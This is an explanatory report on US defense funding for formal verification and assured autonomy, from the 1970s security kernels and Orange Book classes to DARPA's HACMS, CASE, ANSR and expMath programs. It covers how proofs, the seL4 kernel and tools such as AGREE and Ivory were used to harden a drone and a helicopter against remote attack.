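# DARPA and US defense programs for assured autonomy and verified learning systems

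## What do verification and assurance mean, and how does a DARPA program work?

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research for the US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War. The defense establishment has funded work on formal methods since the 1970s. These are mathematical techniques for specifying and analysing software or hardware, and they let engineers prove that a property holds in every case the analysis covers. Since 2017 DARPA has also funded ways to assure systems with learned parts, such as a neural network that processes camera images. Anyone who hopes to build AI with provable safety guarantees can learn from what these programs proved and what the armed services did with the results.

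### Testing, proof and assurance

Suppose a small unmanned truck has a speed limiter. Another computer on the truck sends the limiter a requested speed in hundredths of a kilometre per hour, as a 16-bit whole number from 0 to 65,535. The limiter should pass requests of up to 5,000 (50 km/h) to the motor unchanged and send 5,000 for anything higher. An engineer tests it with 1,000 different requests between 0 and 200 km/h and gets the right output every time. This testing gives direct evidence about those 1,000 inputs, but any claim about the other 64,536 rests on a guess that the limiter handles them the same way.

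A proof starts from the program's two branches. If the request is greater than 5,000, the output is 5,000, which does not exceed the limit. Otherwise, the output is the request itself, which also does not exceed the limit. Every number falls under one of these branches, so the result holds even for inputs that nobody tried. A computer could instantly run all 65,536 cases of this small program, but adding a second input of the same size would make about 4.3 billion combinations, and a program that remembers earlier inputs may have no fixed number of cases.

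Now suppose the programmer chose a signed 16-bit format, in which the bit patterns from 32,768 upward represent negative values. A request of 40,000 (400 km/h, which only a fault or an attacker would send) becomes −25,536. Because that is below 5,000, the limiter passes it on, and the motor controller, which uses the unsigned format, receives a command for 400 km/h. The tests did not reveal the bug because they stopped at 200 km/h. The proof does not reveal it either if the engineer treated requests as ordinary integers. The reasoning is valid, but it applies to a slightly different program from the one in the truck. If the engineer had modeled the program's 16-bit arithmetic, the attempted proof would have failed and exposed the error.

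A proof shows that a model of a system meets a specification under stated assumptions. The specification states precisely what the system must and must not do, and it can be wrong as easily as the model can. A limiter that always outputs zero satisfies the specification "The output never exceeds 5,000". That specification also constrains only the command to the motor, so the truck may still roll down a steep hill at 60. A proof can rule out only the attacks that its model and specification cover. *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems*, a DARPA brochure from 2024 or later, overstates this when it claims that a proof of what software does and does not do "implies someone cannot hack it".

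Even so, proof suits security better than testing does, because security requirements tend to be negative. Rojkes Dombe's *DARPA Looks to Ensure Cyber Resiliency in Weapons Systems* (2017) reported the launch of a program on this problem, Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE). DARPA's *CASE* explains that systems engineers customarily write requirements as testable "shall" statements, while a cyber requirement is often a "shall not". A tester can check that the truck does 30 km/h when told to, but no finite number of tests can show that an attacker's message will never push it past 50.

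Often nobody has written the specification. This is usually true of old military code, according to *Verified Security and Performance Enhancement of Large Legacy Software*, DARPA's page on its V-SPELLS program. DARPA opened V-SPELLS to bidders on July 24, 2020, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Researchers issue formal solicitation on V-SPELLS project to upgrade legacy software* (2020). Another program, SafeDocs, had researchers reconstruct the rules that electronic document formats follow in practice, so they could verify the software that reads such files.

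For software of realistic size people need tools to do the proving:

- A proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, is a program in which people or machines write proofs that the computer checks.
- A model checker explores the states that a model can reach and, if one of them violates the specification, returns the steps that lead there.
- An automated solver (the common kinds are SAT and SMT solvers) searches for values that make a logical formula true. For the limiter, an engineer would ask for a request whose output exceeds 5,000. On the faulty version the solver would return a number such as 40,000. On the correct version it would establish that none exists.

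Any guarantee depends on a trusted computing base, which is the hardware, software and tools that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. For the limiter, this includes the processor and, if the proof is about the source code, the compiler that translates that code into machine instructions. Much of the work in DARPA's programs relies on seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness, which isolates programs from one another so that a break-in to one does not spread. DARPA acknowledges in its brochure that formal methods can require a lot of expertise, and that the tools are less polished than ordinary ones and take more time at the start.

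Assurance is broader than verification. It means justified confidence that a system is fit for its use, whether the evidence is a proof, a test report or an expert's review. DARPA's *HACMS* page defines high assurance as functional correctness plus "appropriate safety and security properties". The program, High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems, hardened a drone and a helicopter against hackers. Someone must still decide whether the evidence is sufficient. DARPA's *ARCOS*, the page for its Automated Rapid Certification Of Software program, calls that decision certification and defines it as determining that a system's risk is acceptable. When DARPA (2019) announced the program, it complained that human reviewers bring their own biases and experience to the task, and that a subsystem certified for one platform must be evaluated again before it can be used in another. One remedy is the assurance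 case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use.

### Why learned components are harder

A learning-enabled component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. Suppose the truck has one that reports pedestrians in camera images. To prove it correct, an engineer needs an exact specification. "Reports a pedestrian whenever there is one" is not exact enough, because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels contain a pedestrian. The specification would have to define whether people in costume, people half hidden behind a van and people on posters count. The lack of an exact statement to prove is a bigger problem than the number of possible images, since the limiter's proof also covered inputs that nobody tried. Alvaro Velasquez, then the manager of the Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning program (ANSR),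 came close to saying this in DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023), where he described trust as confidence in a system's ability to perform "an underspecified task".

Learning from training data also makes defects harder to fix. A programmer can find the limiter's bug in one line, correct it and run the proof again, but no line in a neural network contains the rule for pedestrians. Engineers who find a defect mostly have to retrain the network, and DARPA's *ANSR* warns that retraining may not remove the defect. Older safety standards also fit learned systems badly. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy*, which describes the agency's first program for such systems, notes that those standards assume a system stops learning once it is in service. The agency's answer was continual assurance, in which engineers give a provisional assurance at design time, then monitor and update it in operation.

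These are a sponsor's reasons for spending money, and the stronger claims deserve some caution. The agency wrote for its Assured Autonomy program that machine learning lacks the mathematical framework needed to guarantee correctness, and DARPA (2022) added that it lacks transparency and robustness. But a trained network is a mathematical function, and some statements about it are exact. For some networks, researchers can prove that no tiny change in pixel brightness will alter the network's answer on a given image, although this doesn't prove that the original answer was right.

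### How DARPA runs a program

DARPA has no laboratories. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), it employs a little over 200 government staff, about 100 of them program managers, and spends roughly $3 billion a year, mainly through contracts. In fiscal year 2020, companies did 62% of the work and universities 18%. DARPA calls these contractors "performers." Six technical offices divide the subject matter, and one of them, the Information Innovation Office, ran the calls for proposals for both ANSR and expMath, a program on AI for mathematics.

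A DARPA program depends more on its manager than on the office that runs it. According to DARPA's *Program Managers*, managers conceive a program and define its challenges and milestones. They don't have to use peer review, but their office director and the agency's director must agree to start or stop a project. Managers generally stay three to five years. The agency says this turnover creates a sense of urgency, while critics cited by the Congressional Research Service think it leads to duplicated work because nobody remembers what the agency tried before.

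According to DARPA's *Structured for innovation*, every program begins with eight questions named after George Heilmeier, a former director. Most are about aims, novelty, risk and cost. The last question, as listed in DARPA's *The Heilmeier Catechism*, is what the "mid-term and final 'exams' to check for success" are.

On March 3, 2025, DARPA published *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath)* (2025), a Broad Agency Announcement, which is its usual form of public solicitation. It scheduled a briefing for bidders, or proposers' day, for April 23 and set a final deadline of July 15 for full proposals. For HACMS, the briefing came before the solicitation. The slides in DARPA's *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS)* (2012) are dated February 21, 2012, two days before the agency posted the solicitation, DARPA's *High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS)* (2012). In choosing expMath proposals,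 DARPA gave the most weight to scientific merit and the least to realistic costs. By April 2026 one winner was public, when UCLA (2026) announced a $5 million contract.

The call divides expMath into two technical areas, DARPA's term for the separate jobs within a program. Teams in one build AI that breaks a theorem into lemmas, the intermediate results used to prove it, and translates between ordinary mathematical prose and the language of a proof assistant. Teams in the other design the tests. For example, they might delete a lemma from a research paper and see whether the AI can propose it, prove it and explain the proof. An organisation may bid for both jobs, but DARPA will select it for only one. Tests take place every six months during the 36-month program. The target is to predict and prove the right lemmas in 90% of the problems, a hundred times faster than a graduate student who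 reworks the solution by hand.

Other programs split their time into phases. PROVERS (Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems), which aims to let ordinary software engineers use formal methods, has three phases over 42 months. It also has a red team (a group hired to attack the systems under test) and a separate federally funded research centre that does the measuring, according to DARPA's *PROVERS*. Whether funding continues depends on progress towards the managers' milestones. HACMS began as a four-year plan with an estimated cost of $60 million, according to Security Affairs' *DARPA HACMS program for a software without pervasive vulnerability*.

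Separate evaluators keep performers from grading their own work. But the evaluators are not independent of DARPA, because DARPA pays them and its program manager chose the targets. Their figures deserve more weight than a contractor's press release and less than a finding by someone with no stake in the program.

What happens after a program ends is harder to trace. DARPA warned in 2016 in *Our Research*, the introduction to its archive, that the money moves elsewhere and the staff may no longer be around to answer questions. The HACMS page still describes in the future tense what the program will produce. Such pages are good evidence of DARPA's goals but not of its results.

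DARPA also depends on others to put its results to use, a step it calls transition. Its budget covers research and early technology development, and stops short of the component prototypes and full system development that usually come before a purchase, so a military service or a company has to pick up the bill. The services have sometimes been reluctant; the Air Force at first resisted stealth aircraft. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that transition goes better where:

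- there is military or commercial demand;
- DARPA has had a sustained interest in the field;
- the future user works actively with the project;
- the project meets clearly defined technical goals.

The same auditor first complained in 1974 that DARPA kept poor records of transition, and the Congressional Research Service reports that inconsistent data still make it hard to determine an overall success rate. Each claim that a technology was adopted therefore needs to be checked individually.

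### The programs and their dates

Most of the dates below mark a solicitation or an announcement, and contracts usually start months later. One date on DARPA's site looks wrong. DARPA's *expMath* lists the program's kickoff, with talks addressed to performers, as March 2025, but bidders had until July 2025 to submit proposals, so March 2026 is more likely. This report has no closing date for ARCOS, but Vanderbilt University's *ARCOS Tool Portal Now Open* describes the program in the past tense, which suggests it has ended.

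| Program | Years | Aim | Kind of system |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACMS | Solicited February 2012; demonstration in 2016 | Build software with machine-checked proofs of correctness, safety and security | Embedded software in drones, helicopters and ground vehicles |
| CASE | Launched 2017; complete | Design resistance to cyberattack into a system from the start | Complex embedded systems |
| Assured Autonomy | From 2017 | Provide continual assurance | Vehicles with learning-enabled components |
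| ARCOS | Announced May 2019; apparently over | Automate the evaluation of assurance evidence | Military software, new and old |
| V-SPELLS | Solicited July 2020 | Replace old code piece by piece with verified code | Large legacy software |
| ANSR | Solicited June 2022; teams named September 2023 | Combine machine learning with symbolic reasoning to make assurance easier | Autonomous systems |
| PROVERS | 42 months, under way in the mid-2020s | Make formal methods usable by engineers without training in proof | Defense software that keeps changing |
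| expMath | Solicited March 2025; 36 months, with a planned start in January 2026 | Build an AI co-author that proposes and proves lemmas | AI for pure mathematics |

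## What did US defense funding achieve in verification before 2012?

From about 1970 to 2012, US defense agencies paid for many of the basic ideas and tools of formal verification, but the work produced few finished products. It began as an attempt to protect secrets on computers that several people used at once.

### Sharing a computer without sharing its secrets

Early mainframes ran one job after another, and a military site could protect its data by locking the room. Time-sharing put several users' programs and data in one machine at once, with the users at separate terminals. In *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Schaefer recalls that little kept users' programs apart on an early system in Santa Monica funded by DARPA, then called ARPA. He and some colleagues, who only wanted to get their work done faster, wrote a small program called CANCER that took over the operating system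 and moved other people's programs to make room for their own.

The Air Force wanted to put classified data on such machines. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) explains that the Air Force's Military Airlift Command ran a mostly unclassified cargo and passenger service but occasionally had to classify a mission, and it wanted people without clearances to keep using the same computer. ARPA had organised a task force on the general problem in October 1967, according to *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1979), the public reissue of the group's report. The task force concluded in 1970 that the technology of the day could not do what the airlift command wanted. Roger Schell, an Air Force major, complained that the task force offered almost no solutions, and he commissioned another study.

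Anderson's panel reported in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) that every known team hired to break into an existing system had succeeded, and it put the cost of a typical attack at less than $3,000. After one break-in, engineers made more than 250 changes to a large operating system, which took 10 to 15 person-years. The panel estimated that an attacker could still find a new hole in a repaired system within three months, for about $8,000. To avoid the risk, the Air Force bought separate computers for separate jobs and cleared staff for secrets they didn't need. The panel estimated that these precautions wasted about $100 million a year, but that figure relied on its own guess that they added around 40% to the cost of a system.

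Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device against a list of what that program's user may do. The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three conditions:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- Every access goes through it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Honeywell's GCOS III operating system, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, was far too large to meet the last requirement. The panel proposed putting the security functions into a small "security kernel" beneath the rest of the operating system. If the kernel is correct, mistakes elsewhere cannot leak secrets. A demonstration kernel that the Air Force commissioned soon afterwards had only about 1,000 instructions, according to MacKenzie and Pottinger's *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (1997). The panel asked for $8 million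 over six years to develop a secure prototype, and suggested using program-proving techniques to show that the model, the design and the code agreed.

### A definition of security that could be proved

Proving that a system was secure required an exact definition of "secure". Between 1972 and 1976 the Air Force funded several attempts to write one, and the version by David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research contractor, became the standard. It has two main rules. Under "no read up", a user with a Secret clearance may read Secret files and anything below, but nothing marked Top Secret. Under "no write down", a program reading Secret files may not write to less classified files. The second rule blocks a Trojan horse, a program that does something useful while quietly copying secrets to where an uncleared user can read them.

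Bell and LaPadula showed that security in this sense is inductive. If the system starts in a state that satisfies the rules, and every operation takes it from one such state to another, then no sequence of operations can reach a state that breaks the rules. An engineer can therefore check the kernel's operations one at a time, without having to imagine the attacks.

The model fitted real computers badly. A program that sends documents to printers has to read Top Secret files and also write to the queue for an unclassified printer, which breaks the rule against writing down. Designers had to exempt such programs as "trusted subjects" and then show separately that each one deserved the trust. The model also left out some ways of passing information, called covert channels. For example, if a system blocks changes to a file while someone is reading it, a Top Secret program can signal to an uncleared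 one through an unclassified file that both can read. The Top Secret program sends a 1 by reading the file and a 0 by leaving it alone, and the uncleared program receives the message by trying to write to the file, all without breaking the model's rules. MacKenzie and Pottinger report that developers could slow such channels down but couldn't remove them all.

In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory challenged the definition of security itself. He described a "System Z" that responds to any request by downgrading every user and every file to the lowest level. System Z meets the definition because no file is then classified above any user's clearance. Specialists disagreed about whether this refuted the model, but System Z, like the speed limiter that always outputs zero, meets its specification and is useless.

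### Proofs of operating systems, programs and processors

The most ambitious early project was the Provably Secure Operating System (PSOS), which SRI International, a research institute in California, began designing in 1973 with money from the National Security Agency (NSA). SRI's engineers divided the system into a hierarchy of modules and formally specified each one in a 400-page document. They proved a good deal about whether the specifications matched the security model, but much less about whether any code matched the specifications.

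Other projects had similar trouble. A team at the University of California, Los Angeles, verified 35 to 40% of a kernel for the Unix operating system but never finished. The Defense Department's Autodin II network was supposed to use a verified kernel in daily service, but the request for proposals didn't define "kernel" adequately, and a dispute over what counted as a "formal specification" went to court. The network received security approval two and a half years late, but the department cancelled it in 1982 and chose a design based on ordinary encryption.

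One completed verification used Gypsy, a system that Donald Good developed at the University of Texas at Austin for writing programs and proving properties of them. The verified program, the Encrypted Packet Interface, had more than 4,000 lines. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote an estimate, based on that project, that a trained specialist could verify two to six lines a day and that fewer than 200 such specialists existed.

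SRI's early proofs relied on a theorem prover by Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore. In 1985, the two wrote that a program whose design has been verified is "unworthy of trust" until someone shows that the running program implements that design.

Boyer, Moore and Good later worked at Computational Logic, Inc., an Austin company that DARPA partly funded. By 1989, a team there had verified a compiler for a small subset of Gypsy, the assembler beneath it, and the design of a simple processor beneath that. Each layer's proof assumed only what the proof of the layer below established, so a result about a program in the small language held down to the logic gates. The stack remained a research demonstration, but it removed the compiler and much of the hardware design from the trusted computing base.

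### What class A1 required

In 1981 the Defense Department set up a centre inside the NSA to evaluate commercial products. In August 1983 the centre published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book after its cover, and the department reissued it as a standard in 1985. Lipner's count of completed evaluations shows how the market developed. The count includes some products more than once because vendors had new versions evaluated.

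| Class | What it asked for, in outline | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users decide who may see their files | 1 |
| C2 | The same with tighter controls, including audit records | 32 |
| B1 | Classification labels, and rules that users cannot override | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security policy | 6 |
| B3 | A small, tamperproof reference monitor, and a convincing argument that its specification fits the model | 5 |
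| A1 | The features of B3, with formal techniques and an approved verification tool to show that the specification fits the model | 4 |

An A1 proof therefore covered the design but not the code. The drafts had included a class A2, with proof down to the source code, but the final version had only some speculative remarks about what might lie "beyond A1". The Gypsy figures help explain why. At two to six lines a day, one specialist would have needed between 15 and 45 years to prove the roughly 20,000 lines of trusted code in SCOMP, a secure communications computer from Honeywell. No one completed a code proof for a general-purpose kernel until an Australian team did it for seL4 in 2009.

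Peter Neumann, who led much of SRI's work, defended design proofs by arguing that vendors changed their systems faster than anyone could verify them from top to bottom, and that a proof about code is irrelevant if the specification is wrong. He thought finding flaws in the design would bring the quickest benefit. This was a reasonable research strategy, but a buyer of an A1 product still had to rely on a good deal of testing and manual review.

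SCOMP had become the first A1 system by 1985. MacKenzie and Pottinger next describe Blacker, a set of devices for securing the Defense Data Network, which earned its A1 rating in 1991. The other two A1 systems were probably the GEMSOS kernel and a Boeing network server, since Wikipedia's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* article lists both as examples.

### Why few customers bought verified systems

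Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP and never broke even on it, partly because of the tools. They were slow and couldn't fully process a complex specification, and Honeywell's engineers did many tedious steps by hand. The NSA's centre made this worse by requiring toolmakers to move their software to its own Multics mainframe just as the rest of the world was leaving mainframes. The approved tools then fell under export controls.

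Teams could get better at verification. On early projects, the System Development Corporation kept its mathematicians apart from its programmers. The programmers got ahead of the specification, and the mathematicians ended up deriving it from the code. For Blacker, the company taught each group the other's methods and made the mathematicians review the code. Even so, they wrote and proved the specifications about three times on average before getting the level of detail right.

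Evaluation added years to a product's schedule, and Blacker's took five. Lipner, who dealt with the evaluators as a vendor, describes repeated arguments about what the Orange Book's wording meant. He quotes a 1988 entry in the evaluators' forum that defines "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant". Products could also become outdated without delays from evaluators. Digital Equipment Corporation conceived a secure kernel for its VAX computers in 1981 and didn't begin full field tests until late 1989. By then its hardware was slow for the price, it lacked support for Ethernet, and it offered time-sharing to customers who had moved to workstations. The company canceled the kernel in 1990.

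MacKenzie and Pottinger call this a vicious circle. Proof and evaluation made products late and expensive, so buyers chose newer and less secure ones, and small sales pushed the price up further. The circle was real, but the table suggests that proof was not the main deterrent. According to the criteria, as reprinted by the National Academies, A1 required no architectural features beyond those of B3. A vendor could therefore offer the same protection without formal proof by aiming for B3, yet only five evaluations ended there. Honeywell's marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market for SCOMP's successor by 5% at most compared with B3. The company gave up formal work and aimed for B3.

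The larger problem was that few people wanted what the higher evaluation classes offered. Government buyers asked for strong security and then waived the requirement. Banks worried more about someone altering a record than about someone reading it. Even in the military, a system built on the Bell–LaPadula rules proved almost unusable in a Navy experiment with classified messages. Lipner mainly blames weak demand. He was the manager who cancelled the VAX kernel, so this explanation justifies his own decision, but Honeywell's experience also supports it.

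Some of the research did reach users by another route. The Logical Coprocessing Kernel (LOCK) started as an attempt to meet or exceed A1. Over seven years it turned into the Standard Mail Guard, which its developers deployed under the same government contract, according to Smith (2001) in *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System*. BAE Systems was still selling an updated version of SCOMP in 2014, though Lipner found no other high-security product that had lasted. He concludes that, overall, the Orange Book's costs outweighed its benefits.

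### The NSA tries smaller targets

The NSA continued to fund verification after the market for A1 systems failed, but for more modest systems. One was Tokeneer, an access-control station the agency had developed for a protected area. The NSA hired the British firm Praxis to rebuild the core software and recorded how the work went. According to slides by Praxis High Integrity Systems (2006), the aim was to show that a developer could reach Evaluation Assurance Level 5 at reasonable cost. That level comes from the Common Criteria, the international scheme that replaced the Orange Book.

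Praxis's engineers wrote Tokeneer's specification in Z, a mathematical notation, and its code in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for automated analysis. The core came to 9,939 lines and took 260 person-days, or 38 lines a day including specification and testing, compared with two to six for Gypsy. Only part of the difference was an advance in productivity, because Tokeneer's engineers combined analysis, selected proofs and testing, and didn't prove every line against a full specification.

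The reported defect count has changed over time. Praxis Critical Systems' *Security by Construction Engineering Software to Exceed EAL5* (2004) gives no defects in the code and two in the user manual. When the NSA publicly released the project's files in 2008, Route Fifty's *NSA posts secrets to writing secure code* (2008) repeated the figure of zero. Spinellis read a small part of the code and "was not impressed" (*A Look at Zero-Defect Code*, 2008). AdaCore, which sells the SPARK tools, later reported four defects since delivery. Four in about 10,000 lines is a very good result, but it comes from one small project by a company that specialised in this way of working, and most of the numbers come from firms with a commercial interest.

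The agency also backed separation kernels, which do less than the kernels of the 1970s because they do not handle clearances. A separation kernel divides one computer into partitions that behave like separate machines, and lets information pass only through channels that the designer has listed. This makes the specification simpler. In one step of the machine, the new contents of a partition's memory may depend only on its previous contents and on information that arrives through the listed channels.

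Rockwell Collins, an avionics company, built partitioning of this kind into the microcode of its AAMP7 processor, and its engineers proved the property with ACL2, a descendant of the Boyer–Moore prover. Reviewers compared the mathematical model with the microcode by hand. In 2005 the NSA certified the processor to handle data from unclassified to Top Secret at the same time. In 2008 Green Hills Software's INTEGRITY-178B, which aircraft manufacturers could buy, became the first separation kernel to pass a Common Criteria evaluation at a high level of assurance, with formal proofs among the evidence. The kernel's guarantee was narrower than what Anderson's panel had asked for, because it covered only separation and left the secrecy rules to the software in the partitions.

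### CRASH, META and the ideas that lasted

Around 2010 DARPA started two programs that took up this older work. CRASH, short for Clean-Slate Design of Resilient, Adaptive, Secure Hosts, asked researchers to redesign processors and operating systems from scratch to resist attack. One of its teams brought together SRI and the University of Cambridge. *Capabilities Revisited* (Neumann and Watson, 2010) describes the start of their joint effort to build a layered system around capabilities. A capability is a token that a program cannot forge and that specifies an object and what the token's holder may do to it. PSOS's design had used them almost 40 years earlier. The project produced CHERI, a set of processor extensions that checks a program's use of memory in hardware. The British chip designer Arm later put a version of CHERI into a prototype chip.

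DARPA's META program dealt with whole vehicles. It aimed to develop complex military systems five times faster by checking designs in models before anyone built hardware. For META, Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota developed AGREE, a tool for proving properties of a system from contracts between its parts. A brake controller's contract, for example, might guarantee full braking within 100 milliseconds, assuming the speed sensor is never more than 20 milliseconds late. AGREE checks that the sensor's contract guarantees this limit, and that the contracts together imply the properties the designer wants the vehicle to have. Engineers can then verify each component separately, without the enormous single proof that caused the projects of the 1970s to fail.

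The provers also lasted. SRI's work after PSOS led to the PVS proof assistant, according to a note by Neumann that cnlelema (2020) reposted, and the same funding supported the papers that introduced noninterference, a broader definition of security under which nothing one group of users does can affect what another group sees. SRI was still working on the Air Force's original problem in December 2024, when it published *Exploratory Investigation of Hardware-Software for Highly Assured Multilevel Security (MLS)* (Neumann, 2024), on how to build a computer that can safely hold several levels of secrets at once.

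## How did the HACMS program secure a drone and a helicopter against hackers?

The HACMS program applied two older ideas, the small verified kernel and the contract between components, to the newer problem of attackers taking control of vehicles remotely. Between August 2012 and April 2017, its researchers rebuilt the software of a small drone and much of the software of a Boeing helicopter. Professional hackers who had taken over both aircraft at the start could not take over the rebuilt versions.

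### The vehicles and the attackers

Engineers who wrote vehicle software used to assume that faults would be random, because outsiders couldn't reach the computers. That assumption failed once vehicles were connected to networks. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how the researchers Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage showed in 2010 that they could replace the software on every computer in an ordinary car by plugging into its diagnostic port. A year later they did it without touching the car. One of their methods used a song that played normally on a PC but, in the car's CD player, overran the memory set aside for it and ran their code. From the CD player they could reach the brakes, because the car's internal networks were all connected.

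The aircraft in HACMS had a similar weakness. Their software had no internal barriers, so an attacker who broke into one part could reach the others.

DARPA divided the researchers into an Air Team and a Ground Team. The Air Team called its project Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models, or SMACCM. The team had $18 million for four and a half years, according to *SMACCM*, a project page by Trustworthy Systems, the Australian group behind seL4. Rockwell Collins led the team and built the design tools with the University of Minnesota. Galois, a software research company, wrote most of the new flight code, Trustworthy Systems supplied the operating systems, and Boeing supplied the helicopter.

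The researchers developed their tools on a hobby quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, because every researcher on the program could read and change its software. Only Boeing's engineers had access to the code of the company's Unmanned Little Bird, a 4,700-pound helicopter that can fly itself or carry up to two pilots, so they applied the tools to the helicopter themselves. This arrangement also tested whether anyone besides the inventors could use the tools.

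A red team attacked the vehicles at the start and again at the end of each of three 18-month phases. According to Fisher in *DARPA's HACMS Program*, its members had the source code and design documents and sat in on design meetings. But the rules for the main tests prohibited physical access, and the researchers assumed that the hardware worked correctly. Fisher and colleagues justify the focus on remote attacks by arguing that one attacker can strike many vehicles at once over a wide area, while doing the same in person would take far more resources.

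The Air Team also had to decide what "secure" meant for a military drone. An authorised operator might have good reason to crash one, so the team treated all commands from authorised operators as legitimate. This left the drone with no defence against someone who stole an operator's identity. Software also cannot stop an enemy from jamming the radio. The team settled on requirements that software could meet: the aircraft must reject unauthorised commands, carry out authorised ones promptly when they arrive, and follow a preset plan if it loses contact with the ground.

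### A design that a computer can check

Cofer, Gacek and colleagues explain in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the team began by modeling each aircraft's architecture in AADL (Architecture Analysis and Design Language), a standard notation for embedded systems. Each model lists the software components, the computers they run on and the connections between them, but leaves out the code inside each component. If the model has no connection between two components, no data may pass between them in the finished aircraft.

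Engineers then attached a contract to each component and checked the contracts with AGREE, the tool from DARPA's META program. Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), the team's final technical report, gives a detailed example. The Little Bird follows a NATO protocol that lets any compliant ground station control any compliant drone, subject to permission levels. A station at level 3 may operate the camera, level 4 adds steering, and level 5 adds take-off and landing. The engineers wrote contracts for five components that handle messages between the ground and the flight controls. AGREE proved from these contracts, for example, that the current level is 4 whenever a navigation command reaches the component that acts on it.

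If AGREE can't prove a property, it returns a scenario in which every component satisfies its contract and the property still fails. A proof covers only the contracts, so the engineers had to use other methods, such as model checking or tests, to show that each component's code satisfied its contract. The Little Bird proof also relied on simplifications, such as the assumption that no task on the computer interrupts another.

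For other claims, which depended on the layout of the system, the team built Resolute, which generates an assurance case from the AADL model. One claim was that the quadcopter's motor controller receives only commands that have passed decryption. Resolute checked every connection into the motor controller except those that carried sensor data. A connection passed if nobody could alter it and it came from the decryption component. It also passed if it came from a component that received only decrypted messages, which Resolute established by repeating the check on that component's incoming connections. In one trial model, a safety controller could send messages to the drone without going through decryption, and Resolute marked the claim as failed.

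The real quadcopter had seven times as many software components as the trial model, and some of them sent messages in loops that could keep the check running forever. After the team rewrote the rule, Resolute listed every component that a message could reach before decryption and confirmed that none of them had access to the motor controller.

### Code without memory errors

Most embedded software is written in C or C++, which rely on the programmer to keep data within the memory reserved for it. Suppose a C program reserves ten slots for a radio message and an attacker sends twelve values. Unless the program checks the length, the last two values overwrite whatever comes next in memory, and an attacker who knows what is there can choose those values to take over the program.

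Galois designed a language called Ivory in which programmers cannot make this mistake. An index into a ten-slot array can only have a value from 0 to 9, and the compiler rejects a program that breaks this rule. Ivory also restricts conversions between number types. If the speed limiter on the unmanned truck had received its requests as unsigned numbers and converted them to signed ones, Ivory would have required the programmer to specify how to handle requests above 32,767, the range in which the bug occurred.

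The Ivory compiler translates programs into C because the team depended on existing tools that accept only C. Galois had not finished proving this translation correct. Ivory's rules also could not exclude some errors, such as arithmetic overflow and division by zero, so the compiler inserted checks for these that run with the program. The quadcopter's software contained about 2,500 of these checks, and the team hoped to prove later that none would ever fail. Ivory is designed to exclude memory errors, but a component written in it can still behave incorrectly.

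Components also need code that passes messages between them and gives each one its turn on the processor. Galois's programmers first wrote this code by hand in C, without Ivory's protections. They then spent about four engineer-months on Tower, an extension of Ivory in which a programmer declares the tasks and the channels between them. Tower generates the connecting code and rejects a program that sends the wrong type of data through a channel. It can also produce an AADL model of the resulting system for the checking tools.

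### Separation, and building the final system

None of this would help if one program could write into another's memory. Each aircraft had a flight-control computer to keep it stable and a mission computer to communicate with the ground and run the camera. On both mission computers, seL4 kept the components apart and allowed only the connections in the model. The camera software ran on an ordinary copy of Linux inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that seL4 confined to its own partition. On the quadcopter, this partition could send the rest of the system only the outlines of objects the camera had spotted.

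The flight-control computers had weaker protection. The quadcopter's chip had no hardware to separate one program's memory from another's, so the team used eChronos, a small operating system it had partly verified, and relied on Ivory to keep programs within their memory bounds. The Little Bird kept VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a correctness proof. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the mission computer stood between the flight-control computer and the outside world.

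The last tool, Trusted Build, generated the connecting code and the operating system's settings from the AADL model, so that the software on the aircraft would match the design the engineers had checked. The team did not verify most of Trusted Build itself.

Some of the worst bugs appeared where separate parts met. Ivory and Trusted Build each generated a description of a function that received the current time, but one specified the time itself and the other specified the memory address where it was stored. The C tools never compared the two descriptions, and the mismatch occasionally froze the quadcopter's software. According to Rockwell Collins, the most trouble came from drivers, the programs that operate individual devices. Proofs about drivers need an accurate model of the device, which manufacturers rarely supply. One faulty driver kept crashing the quadcopter's software under heavy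 load, and the team fixed it only two weeks before the demonstration that closed Phase 2.

### How much of each aircraft changed

DARPA says the researchers used formal methods to rewrite about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. This matches Fisher and colleagues' count of the drone's high-assurance code at the end of Phase 1. A block of old code remained then because Galois could not convert everything in 18 months. In Phase 2, Galois replaced that block with a flight controller written entirely in Ivory.

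Rockwell Collins goes further and says all of the final quadcopter's software was written or rewritten from scratch with the program's technologies. This slightly exaggerates, because the mission computer still had some drivers in handwritten C and the camera still ran on Linux. DARPA's 80% probably understates how much code the team eventually replaced. But it doesn't measure how much code was proved correct, since much of the new code was written in Ivory and had only that language's guarantee against memory errors.

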